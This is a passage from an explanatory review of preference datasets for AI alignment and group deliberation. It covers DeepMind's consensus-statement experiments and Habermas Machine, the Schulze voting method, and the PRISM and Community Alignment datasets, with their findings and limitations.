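Another possible reason is that Bradley–Terry scores are unique only up to an added constant, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes. In DeepMind's data, the same person rated both statements in every pair, so the data did not fix one person's scores relative to another's. Adding 5 to the fifth person's scores for both statements would leave all predicted choices unchanged. Statement A would then have scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and B would have 5, 5, 4, 4 and 9. A would still win on the mean by 0.6 points, but it would now also win on the minimum and the product.

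This problem therefore affects the other two rules but not the mean. Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that people's scores were comparable. Scores from a single network may be roughly comparable in practice, but if they weren't, the minimum rule may often have protected the wrong person. This makes the null result weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter.

In 2025, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* again focused on the worst-off member, using opinions from DeepMind's later Habermas Machine data. It mainly measured how well a language model could predict the wording of the statement from one person's opinion. Participants did not rate the statements, so the results don't show whether the least satisfied person would notice the difference.

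The house-price example, which the researchers chose at random, shows how choosing by the mean could leave out a minority's view. The system's final statement began "We believe" and then repeated one participant's opinion almost word for word, including the remark about not wanting "a handout to the idle". Most of the group favoured subsidies, so the statement plausibly had a high predicted mean, but it contained nothing from the participant who opposed them.

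### How well the statements did

The main evaluation compared the full system, choosing by the mean, with three simpler versions. Two were Chinchilla with only a prompt, one with worked examples and one without. The third was the fine-tuned writing model without the preference model. It was otherwise the same as the full system, so comparing the two isolates what the preference model added. The researchers recruited 530 people in groups of five for questions on familiar topics and 267 in groups of four for new topics.

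Groups preferred the full system's statements to those from the prompted models more than 70% of the time, but its advantage over the fine-tuned model alone was much smaller. Bakker and colleagues' regression coefficients imply that, on familiar topics, fine-tuning on well-written statements raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49%, and adding the preference model then raised them by about 13%. On new topics, fine-tuning raised the odds by about 42% and the preference model by about 30%.

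Everyone at least somewhat agreed with the full system's statement 40.8% of the time (95% interval 35.4 to 46.2) on divisive rounds, when participants had just taken opposite sides. The width of the interval suggests that this figure combines the groups of four and the groups of five. Bakker and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model reached 31.9% without a preference model, and Chinchilla with only a prompt reached 33.8%. So most of the success came from replacing a blunt position statement with a more careful paragraph, and the preference model added about nine points. If the researchers removed inconsistent raters before counting, "everyone" meant only three or four people in an average group of five.

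In a separate evaluation, participants in groups of four rated three of the system's statements and the opinions of the other three members. Among 189 people answering questions on familiar topics, participants rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time (61 to 69). For 186 people on new topics, the figure was 59.5% (56 to 63). The other members had written to express their own views, not to please the group, so this doesn't show that the system was better than a human mediator.

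The researchers also trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters, a fiftieth of Chinchilla's size, on the same data. In a test with 224 people, groups preferred its statements to those of the prompted Chinchilla about 75% of the time, so training on the ratings evidently helped more than the larger model's extra size. But all these comparisons are with language models from 2022, so they are weak evidence of how the method would do against a current chatbot given the same opinions.

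### Leaving people out

The system could have done well by writing statements that almost anyone in Britain would accept, whatever the particular group thought. The researchers could test this because they had left some participants' opinions out when generating statements. In each training round, two of the six statements drew on all five opinions, two on four and two on three. The researchers originally did this to collect data for different numbers of opinions, but it also meant that participants sometimes rated statements written without their input, without being told which ones.

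In the main evaluation, the researchers used groups of five and compared the median agreement of the people whose opinions the system had used with that of the people it had left out. Being included made a modest difference of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (0.21 to 0.73). The test doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. Leaving out an opinion withholds it from both the writing model and the preference model, so the writing model alone could have produced the difference.

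### Did people rate the writing?

The separate quality ratings help answer the objection that participants agreed with whatever read well. Leaving out someone's opinion lowered their quality rating by only 0.10 points (interval −0.05 to 0.25), significantly less than it lowered their agreement (p = 0.0036). People who were left out thought the statements were about as well written as other participants did, but agreed with them less, so fluency cannot explain the 0.47-point gap in agreement.

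Better writing could still explain much of the system's advantage over the simpler versions. The full system also received more "excellent quality" ratings than those versions. And fine-tuning, which selected statements for quality and ignored agreement, raised agreement more than the preference model did. That is what one would expect if better writing wins people over, though some of the gain may have come from learning what a consensus statement looks like, which involves more than good style.

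Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly why people preferred the statements. They say participants may have used quality as a proxy for agreement, which could give confident or authoritative writers more influence on the result. To investigate this, they could have used their data to compare agreement only between statements that the same person had rated equal in quality, and seen how much of the system's advantage remained. They report no such analysis.

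## The Habermas Machine dataset of 2024: rankings, critiques and a representative sample

Between January and August 2023, DeepMind researchers collected a larger dataset of the same kind, and this time they released it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the project in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their summary, proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

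As in 2022, one model wrote statements and an opinion-conditional preference model chose among them, but the participants did more. They ranked the statements, criticised the winner in writing, ranked a revised set, and stated their positions before and after the session. One experiment used 200 people selected to resemble the UK population.

### One question, start to finish

The researchers wrote 175 seed questions, and Chinchilla generated 10,000 more. After vetting, about 5,500 distinct questions remained, including whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatise the National Health Service. In all, 45% of the questions were lost, compared with about one in six in the 2022 project, but the 45% may include duplicates, which the 2022 project removed before it started counting.

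The training data cover only 1,630 of these questions, which 2,473 people discussed in 578 groups. At three questions per group, the groups held at most 1,734 discussions, so nearly every training question went to a single group.

A group usually had five members and spent about an hour on three questions. Everyone knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. Participants first rated their agreement with the position statements and the importance of each question. Then, for each question:

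1. They wrote an opinion in private, with the same limits on time and length as in 2022. The average was 65 words.
2. They read several candidate statements, rated each for agreement and for quality, and ranked them by how much they agreed.
3. The group received the top-ranked statement, and each person privately wrote a critique of it.
4. The model wrote revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and participants rated and ranked these too.
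5. They chose between the first winner and the revised winner, and answered a short survey about whether their view had changed.

After the last question, they rated the position statements and the importance of the questions again.

### What a critique adds

A ranking shows which statement a person prefers, but not what would have to change for them to accept it. Someone who ranks a statement on the voting age second may object to one sentence or to the whole statement, and their critique can show which. The researchers trained the writing model on critiques paired with revised statements that people had rated highly. The preference model also takes a person's critique and opinion as input when it scores the revisions.

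In the three main evaluation cohorts, participants chose the revised winning statement over the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. To test whether this was only because they saw the revised statement last and had put work into it, the researchers recruited another 245 people. All of them wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. Groups preferred the statements informed by critiques, even after the researchers controlled for length.

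*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes fine-tuning language models to produce the critique a particular participant would have written. Its dataset has the same parts as the Habermas Machine dataset: a question, written opinions, a draft statement, critiques and a revision.

### Training on rankings

A participant who ranks four statements without ties supplies six pairs, each with a preferred statement and a less preferred one. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to such pairs, with the participant's opinion as part of the input. In 2022 they had made the pairs from agreement ratings and dropped near-ties, so a participant who found all the statements about equally acceptable contributed almost no pairs. With rankings, that participant can contribute as many pairs as anyone else, but some of the preferences will be close to random.

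The preference model has 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers also trained it to predict whether a participant rated a statement's quality as high or low, so what it learns about agreement is not entirely separate from what it learns about good writing.

The writing model still drafts 16 candidate statements for each group, but the preference model now predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues call this a simulated election and attribute most of the groups' agreement with the final statements to it. In 2022, fine-tuning the writing model had helped more than adding the preference model.

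### Near-copies and the Schulze method

The 2022 system averaged the members' predicted scores, which assumed that scores were comparable between people. Rankings don't require this assumption because they use only each person's order of preference.

But near-identical candidates can change the winner when rankings are used, though not when scores are averaged. This is a risk here because one model writes all 16 candidates from the same opinions, so some are likely to be close paraphrases.

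Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age and two want to keep it at 18. With one statement for each side, lowering it wins by three votes to two. Now suppose the model writes three versions of the statement for lowering it (L1, L2 and L3) and one for keeping it (K):

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | L1 | L2 | L3 | K |
| Participant 2 | L2 | L3 | L1 | K |
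| Participant 3 | L3 | L1 | L2 | K |
| Participants 4 and 5 | K | L1 | L2 | L3 |

If the system counted only first choices, K would win with two votes against one for each of the others, even though three of the five people ranked it last.

Averaging the ranks fails in the opposite way, by rewarding copies. Suppose the model writes one statement for lowering the age, one for keeping it, and a near-copy of the second that everyone ranks just behind the original. If three of five people favor lowering the age, the statement for lowering it has an average rank of (1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 1.8, and the one for keeping it has (2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.6. The minority's statement has the lower average and wins, but only because of the near-copy.

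The researchers chose the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. In the table, K loses to every version of L by three to two. L1 beats L2 by four to one and L3 by three to two, so L1 wins.

Sometimes the majorities form a circle, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. The method then compares chains of majorities, where a chain is only as strong as its narrowest majority. A ranks above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. In a three-way circle, this means ignoring the narrowest of the three majorities.

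Voting theorists call the protection against copies "independence of clones". It covers only candidates that every voter ranks next to one another, so a paraphrase may not qualify if one changed word offends a voter. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the discussion forum LessWrong, cites resistance to strategic voting as another reason for the choice. Participants can't vote strategically when their votes are predicted, but they could still exaggerate in their written opinions.

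The method also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so it can't protect a single person who strongly objects, which the minimum rule of 2022 was meant to do.

### The small tuned model against Gemini

The supplement to the *Science* paper compares the 1.4-billion-parameter preference model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. The researchers gave Gemini the question and one person's opinion, and had it rank the candidate statements in two different ways. Gemini predicted both individual rankings and the group's overall ranking better than chance, but always significantly worse than the preference model.

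In 2024, general reading ability did not make up for a lack of training on thousands of real rankings. The small model had an advantage because it had learned from British participants judging the same kind of statement, while Gemini had only a prompt. Current models are far stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the result may not hold for them.

A newer paper, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, reports tests of a Habermas Machine procedure with Gemma 2 9B, a small open Google model, against keeping the best of N drafts (best-of-N). The score measures how poorly a statement fits the worst-off member's opinion, so lower is better. Best-of-N did better at every N. The Habermas Machine procedure scored 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with fifty, so extra candidates didn't help it.

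Gemma wrote the statements and no participants rated them, so this doesn't measure how good DeepMind's preference model is. A more direct test would be to have a current model predict the rankings DeepMind collected. But those rankings have been public since 2024, so a newer model may have seen them in training.

### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus for each statement the group preferred, up to about half their base pay. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. This test did not include the critique phase.

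Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, and length affected both the rankings and the ratings. The researchers report that the advantage in agreement ratings remained after they controlled for length, but in the main text they don't report the same for the 56% preference rate.

This is a small advantage over mediators who were not professionals. The researchers put more weight on speed, since the machine took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

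### How far groups moved

The three main cohorts had 1,692 participants in 349 groups, who completed 1,047 rounds. Group members disagreed at the start of 803 rounds (77%). That is well above the 50.6% in the earlier groups of five, if the researchers counted disagreement as they had in 2022. Random groups of five would disagree about 77% of the time if every question split the public about 75:25.

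The researchers measured group agreement much as in 2022, but in percentage points and with neutral members counted in the total. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in the first cohort the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a group of five with no neutral members, one person joining the majority raises the measure by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points would result if one person switched sides in one of every five such groups and nobody else moved.

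This fits what people reported. They said their view had not changed in 60.3% of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30.1%.

People may move closer to agreement simply because they learn what others think. To check this, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate one another's opinions, with no group statement. Agreement in these groups didn't change significantly (−0.5 points, p = 0.64), and the difference from the main cohorts was statistically significant. But these participants also skipped the critique phase, so they spent less time writing about each question, which may account for part of the difference.

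The machine also may not be needed for opinions to converge. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that any well-liked group statement can bring people closer together.

The majority grew more often than the minority, in 29 to 32% of rounds compared with 20 to 26%. To see whether the statements neglected minorities, Tessler and colleagues used a sentence encoder to place each opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques seem to have moved the statements towards the minority.

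That analysis depends on the encoder capturing what a text argues for, not just its wording. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested this with sets of three texts: a participant's opinion, a paraphrase of it, and a version with nearly the same words but the opposite position. An encoder from the family DeepMind used rated the paraphrase as closer to the opinion only 48.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. But DeepMind used only the part of the encoding that separated "agree" from "disagree", and positions on that scale correlated with people's own ratings at 0.64. I would trust the minority weights as a rough average, but not as a check on any single statement.

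### Two hundred people from the Sortition Foundation

In all but one experiment, the participants were a convenience sample from a crowdsourcing site. The 2026 essay by Tessler and colleagues describes the training participants as reasonably representative on self-reported demographics, except that too few were over 65.

The researchers recruited people for what they called a virtual citizens' assembly through the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such assemblies. It used stratified random sampling, drawing people at random within set categories. The 200 people it recruited matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Those characteristics don't include party, past vote or position on Brexit, so the sample could have leaned left or right.

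The assembly met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so each question has up to 200 answers instead of about five, though the margin of error is still about seven percentage points either way. The questions covered topics that participants in the training data had rated as important. This gave the public some influence on the agenda, which partly answers Palomo Hernández's complaint that an AI system set it.

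The researchers found some evidence of movement in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

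Views on Brexit didn't move. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but this could be chance.

These analyses were exploratory, and Tessler and colleagues call the evidence for the last three rows of the table more marginal. They describe no parallel assembly that discussed the same questions without the machine, so the changes might have come from spending three weeks thinking about politics. They also checked whether groups moved towards "agree" when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant link (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07), but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

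The assembly had no fact-finding phase and no expert testimony, although citizens' assemblies normally have both. Participants responded only to the question and to the statements the machine wrote from the group's opinions and critiques. Their final positions are more considered than a five-minute answer, but they are not informed opinions in the strict sense.

Agreement with the statements was about as high in the assembly as among the crowdsourced participants, and group agreement rose in the same way. The researchers also reweighted the crowdsourced data by demographic traits and got similar results. Both checks suggest that demographic imbalance did not produce the main findings. But reweighting can correct only for traits the researchers measured, and it can't supply the views of older people who never use crowdsourcing sites.

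### The public files

DeepMind put the questions and the human feedback on the code-sharing site GitHub and the research archive Zenodo. *Habermas Machine Dataset*, a third-party copy, lists four tables: comparisons between candidate statements, final preference rankings, ratings of the position statements, and survey answers from each round. The tables are in Parquet, a compressed format that standard data-analysis software can read. The data include each rater's responses, so a researcher can train a preference model on individual choices or try a different voting rule on the same rankings.

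Blair and colleagues used the data to generate artificial examples, then trained an encoder on them to put texts close together when the same person would endorse both. They tested the encoder on 11 datasets from other projects.

*Habermolt* (2026) reuses the design with AI agents standing in for people. Each agent can propose its own statement if it judges that an important position is missing. All the agents then rank the proposals, and the Schulze method again picks the winner. Unlike in the Habermas Machine, the candidate statements don't all come from one central model, but people see or rank them only if they check on their agents.

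### Whether agreement is the right target

Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine overemphasises agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions, alone and in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. In Volpe's reading, consensus is a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not its goal.

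*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the rankings cannot show whether participants worked through their differences or the model found a wording that nobody minded, since participants would rank the statement highly in either case. The paper does not claim that DeepMind's result is wrong. It proposes a test similar to the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares how far pairs of people agree on the underlying considerations with how far they agree on what to do. If discussion has improved their reasoning, the two levels of agreement should match more closely afterwards.

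Vague wording can make a statement acceptable to everyone. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* tests this on about 70 of the machine's statements for each of eight topics. Language models played people with different outlooks and judged whether a statement permitted various concrete cases. If a share x of the judgements on a case is "permitted", the case scores 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when all the judgements match and 1 when they split evenly. A statement's ambiguity is its average score across the cases.

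In groups that started out divided, the vaguer statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or "slightly agree" ones, while disagreement hardly changed. So vagueness does not seem to have won over opponents. The evidence is correlational, and the simulated judgements have been checked against human ones only once, on 20 university speech policies, with a correlation of 0.48.

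In reply to the general criticism, Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement need not express a single view and can set out the range of opinions in the group. People may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process, even if they don't agree with all of it, and use it as shared information for later proposals. The researchers also accept that the machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement, and they say the machine should be part of a larger process.

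This account reasonably describes what such a statement could be, but it fits the data less well. Participants ranked the statements by how much they agreed with them. A group of 155 outsiders, who judged the statements from the mediator experiment, found the machine's clearer and more informative than the human ones, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

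*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that developers could prompt the writing model to describe where a group disagrees. The preference model would still select the description it predicted people would agree with most. To train one to select accurate descriptions, researchers would need new rankings from people asked how fairly each statement represents the group.

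## PRISM and Community Alignment: ratings of chatbot answers from many countries

Participants in the PRISM dataset chose their own subjects, discussed them with chatbots and rated the replies, whereas in both DeepMind projects the researchers chose the questions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in November and December 2023. Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta, has a similar design. While building it, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that the replies were often too alike for raters to show where they disagreed (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025).

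### A survey and six conversations

PRISM's participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and earned £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. They first filled in a survey about their age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity, work and country. They also described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for how an AI system should behave. An anonymous ID links these answers to each rating the person later gave. The demographic questions did not cover party or political leaning, so anyone who wants to compare left and right has to infer each participant's leaning from what they wrote.

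The survey also asked participants how much various qualities in a chatbot matter, on a hidden scale from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. People disagreed much more about how much it matters that a chatbot match their values. The average was 54, and answers spread widely on both sides. These stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons participants gave after each conversation for preferring a reply, although Kirk and colleagues think the design of the task may partly explain this.

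The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations, two of each of three types. Participants chose the type before they started typing. An "unguided" conversation could be about anything, the second type was about something important to them or their values, and the third was about "something controversial or where people would disagree in your community, culture or country". The researchers gave no list of topics.

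Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two replies at each turn for the participant to rate.

Kirk and colleagues recruited at least 300 people each in the UK and the US, matching the samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and later corrected for some remaining skew. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to give each world region a similar number of participants. The overall sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and about 99% of the text is in English. Some regional labels are also misleading. For example, 94% of the participants listed under the Middle East were from Israel.

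### What people chose to talk about

The researchers used a program to group the opening messages by meaning. It sorted 70% of them into 22 topics and left the rest unassigned. Every topic except climate change was significantly linked to the type of conversation. Controversy-guided conversations were more often about abortion, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, or the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Values-guided ones were more often about relationships, religion and job hunting, and unguided ones about recipes, travel and popular culture.

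DeepMind's 2022 filter may have kept out some of these subjects. Although PRISM invited controversy, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 634 of its 106,554 texts as harmful, or 0.6% (the main text of the paper gives 0.06%). The share was higher for participants' own messages, at 1.7%, and the tool may have missed some harmful content.

Topics also varied with participants' backgrounds. Older people talked about elections more than younger people did, and women and non-binary people raised gender issues more than men did. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. After accounting for the type of conversation, 11% of the tested links between background and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Even so, most small clusters of similar messages came from demographically mixed groups.

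Letting people choose what to ask means they rate answers to questions they thought worth asking. But it also makes their ratings hard to compare, because differences in topic can be mistaken for differences in taste. If Americans give lower scores than Canadians, they may be harder to please, or they may have asked more about abortion and received more evasive answers. Kirk and colleagues give the example that men might ask more about aliens, a subject on which one model happens to be weak.

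Having people ask the same question doesn't fully solve this. Each person gets four models drawn at random from 21, which allows 5,985 possible sets, so two people who type identical words will almost never get the same four. They have about a 60% chance of sharing at least one model, but that model may word its reply differently each time.

The researchers found some near-identical questions from different people. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within such clusters, so differences in topic can't explain all the disagreement. But fourteen people are too few to estimate how religious and non-religious people differ, especially when they weren't all rating the same replies.

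PRISM also has no equivalent of DeepMind's position statements. A participant who rates a reply about abortion 20 out of 100 may disagree with it, find it patronising or be annoyed that the model refused to take a side. The written feedback sometimes clarifies the reason, but it covers the whole conversation. A developer could train a preference model on each person's description of their values, though a description such as "honesty and hard work" would reveal little about their view on abortion.

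### Who takes part, and which model wins

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using 6,669 conversations from participants who had completed equal numbers of each type. Their method resembles PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. An imaginary person moves repeatedly from model to model, more often towards those that win head-to-head comparisons, and a model ranks higher the more time that person spends at it.

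The ranking of models changed with the subject. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations guided toward controversy but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. The ranking also changed with the participants. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven in Africa.

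The regional results are uncertain. In random samples of 100 participants, the top ten models were hard to separate, so part of a seven-place move in one region could be chance. People in different regions also discussed different things, which may have affected the rankings.

The rankings also don't show which political views people preferred. Longer replies scored higher, as did replies that used numbered points or ended in a question. Replies with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" scored lower, and outright refusals scored lower still. These features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, but they suggest that raters were partly judging whether a model would engage with a subject.

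In another analysis, the researchers simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, picked each group's highest-rated model and checked how the wider population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the US population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but they chose worse for non-white Americans, which the overall average did not show.

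No model was most people's first choice. In the US sample, the best performer won about 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, well above the 25% expected from random picking.

### When all the answers share the same values

Having 21 models might seem enough to guarantee a range of views. Zhang and colleagues argue that it isn't. One of their examples is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss":

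1. Some people would like a reply that draws on religious faith, and others would prefer a secular one.
2. A chatbot asked four times produces four secular replies.
3. Religious and secular raters both have to choose among them, so they go by warmth, length or wording.
4. The data show which wording people liked, but not that they wanted different kinds of comfort.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same result. Suppose a person's score for a text is q + w × v, where q is how well written the text is, v is its position on some question of values, and w is how strongly that person favours one side. The predicted choice between texts A and B depends on the difference between their scores:

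(q of A − q of B) + w × (v of A − v of B)

If both texts take the same position, the second part is zero for any w, so a believer and an atheist have the same predicted choice. Recruiting thousands more raters won't help, because their choices won't depend on w either.

The researchers tested whether this happens in practice using two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

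The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four replies to each. For the requests that tested these scales, two replies leaned toward opposite ends, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

People's choices spread across both scales in every country. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge where the answers fell on the scales. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the participants had scores in the range the models covered. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

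The 41% figure comes from the main analysis, which excludes every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, because including that answer gave one side an extra option. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, and Indians 35%. Many people were evidently content with it, at least for everyday requests, although some may simply have found it better written.

The individual scores are also noisy. About 14 of each person's 20 requests tested these two scales. If these were split evenly, an American who chose the default at the average rate would have had fewer than three usable choices per scale. If people chose at random three times among the two opposing replies and the balanced one, about 74% would still lean to one side. Some of the spread in scores is therefore probably chance, and people may differ less than the survey suggests.

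But neither problem makes the models' answers more varied. When the researchers drew four ordinary answers from a model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time.

### Asking for four different answers at once

Sampling four answers separately adds little variety, because each is likely to be the model's usual response. Zhang and colleagues instead had one model write all four together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another like it less likely.

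The request "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" illustrates the difference. When GPT-4o wrote each reply separately, every one began with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four together, one suggested starting the task for just five minutes, and another said that slowing down to enjoy a conversation was worthwhile in itself. Across the everyday requests, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value.

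The researchers then tested whether the extra variety helped a model learn preferences. They took the opening messages from PRISM and prepared three sets of answers: ordinary ones from a single Llama model, PRISM's original ones from 21 models, and deliberately varied ones from a single Llama model. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always preferred one value, such as tradition. The researchers trained models on these choices, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with those of the untrained versions. A win rate of 50% means the training made no difference.

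The results below are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It was trained first on the winning answers and then with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model using preferred and rejected texts without training a separate preference model.

| Value to learn | Ordinary answers, one model | Original PRISM answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
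| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The varied answers gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons across values, methods and model sizes. In the exception, the small model was given ten examples of survival-oriented choices in its prompt instead of being trained on them. Its win rate was 42.8% with the varied answers and 49.4% with PRISM's. Some other gains were small, especially for secular-rational values, which the models already favoured.

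GPT-4o, rather than human raters, made the choices in this experiment. It also judged the results, matching the researchers' labels about 86% of the time on one scale and 78% on the other. A rater with one fixed priority is much easier to learn from than a real person, who may care about religion in one conversation and brevity in the next. The failure of ordinary answers is therefore more convincing, because even such consistent choices taught the model little. The experiment is weaker evidence that varied answers would help as much with human raters, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is the weaker one.

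### Four answers about immigration

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their country should admit fewer immigrants. Four cautious replies might all mention labour shortages and pressure on housing, then say the answer depends on one's priorities. A supporter and an opponent of immigration may both choose the clearest reply.

Now suppose the replies take different lines:

- The country should admit fewer people until housing and public services catch up.
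- It should keep the total the same but give more places to skilled workers.
- It should admit more people because the population is ageing.
- It should put refugees first, whatever the effect on the economy.

The choice now depends partly on the rater's politics. In the formula, let v be 1 for a reply that favours more immigration and −1 for one that favours less, and let w be 1 for a rater who supports more immigration and −1 for one who opposes it. Suppose the pro-immigration reply is also slightly better written, by 0.5. The supporter chooses it 92% of the time and the opponent 18%. If both replies were neutral and one was better written by the same amount, both raters would choose it 62% of the time, and their choices would not show that they disagree about immigration.

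In this example, if the model writes a strong case for admitting more people and a weak one for admitting fewer, some people who want fewer admitted will choose the strong case and appear to support admitting more. Not everyone will find their own position among the four answers, either. Wu and Bodhwani point out that generating many different answers doesn't guarantee that they cover the positions people hold. DeepMind's candidate statements started from opinions that group members had written, whereas here the model has to predict what people might think.

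Someone who strongly opposes immigration may still want a chatbot to stay neutral. If all four replies are partisan, that person has to choose a side, and a developer could wrongly conclude that they want one-sided answers. Including a balanced reply would help separate their views on immigration from how they want a chatbot to answer. PRISM's sliders would also help, because someone who disliked all four replies could give them all low scores.

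### What Community Alignment contains

Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Participants could use English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. In each comparison, the participant chose one of four replies, which yields three training pairs, each made of the chosen reply and one of the others. All four replies were deliberately varied, except in the first turn, when one was a default reply.

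The typical participant in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers can learn much more about each person. Participants also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. These explanations can show whether someone rejected an answer for its politics or its tone.

A data-labelling company recruited the participants and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They were told to use only their own opinions. In some attention tests, only one of the four replies was relevant to the request. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed these or other quality checks. These attention tests don't reward any particular view, unlike training raters until they agree with the researchers.

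Recruitment was less successful. The researchers wanted participants to resemble each country's users of generative AI rather than its voters. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. In India, 74% of participants were aged 18 to 34 and 69% were men. The instructions were in English, so even participants who rated replies in Hindi or Portuguese needed to know some English. The researchers later selected 2,215 participants who matched their targets more closely on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not do the same for education.

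Community Alignment recorded participants' political leaning but did not try to balance it. Among the American participants, 33% described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. In Italy, the figures were 27% and 9%, and in India, about 18% chose each side. Many others chose the centre, declined to answer or said they didn't think of themselves in those terms.

Unlike PRISM, Community Alignment had many people rate the same replies, with at least ten people rating each of 2,582 sets of replies. But the researchers had a Llama model generate the shared requests and told it to avoid politics, hate speech, misinformation and civil rights, among other subjects. Participants could still raise political questions in their own messages, but then different people rated different texts, as in PRISM. Some American studies have had left-wing and right-wing raters judge the same political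 answers, but neither of these datasets was designed to do that.

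## Partisans rating model answers to political questions in the United States

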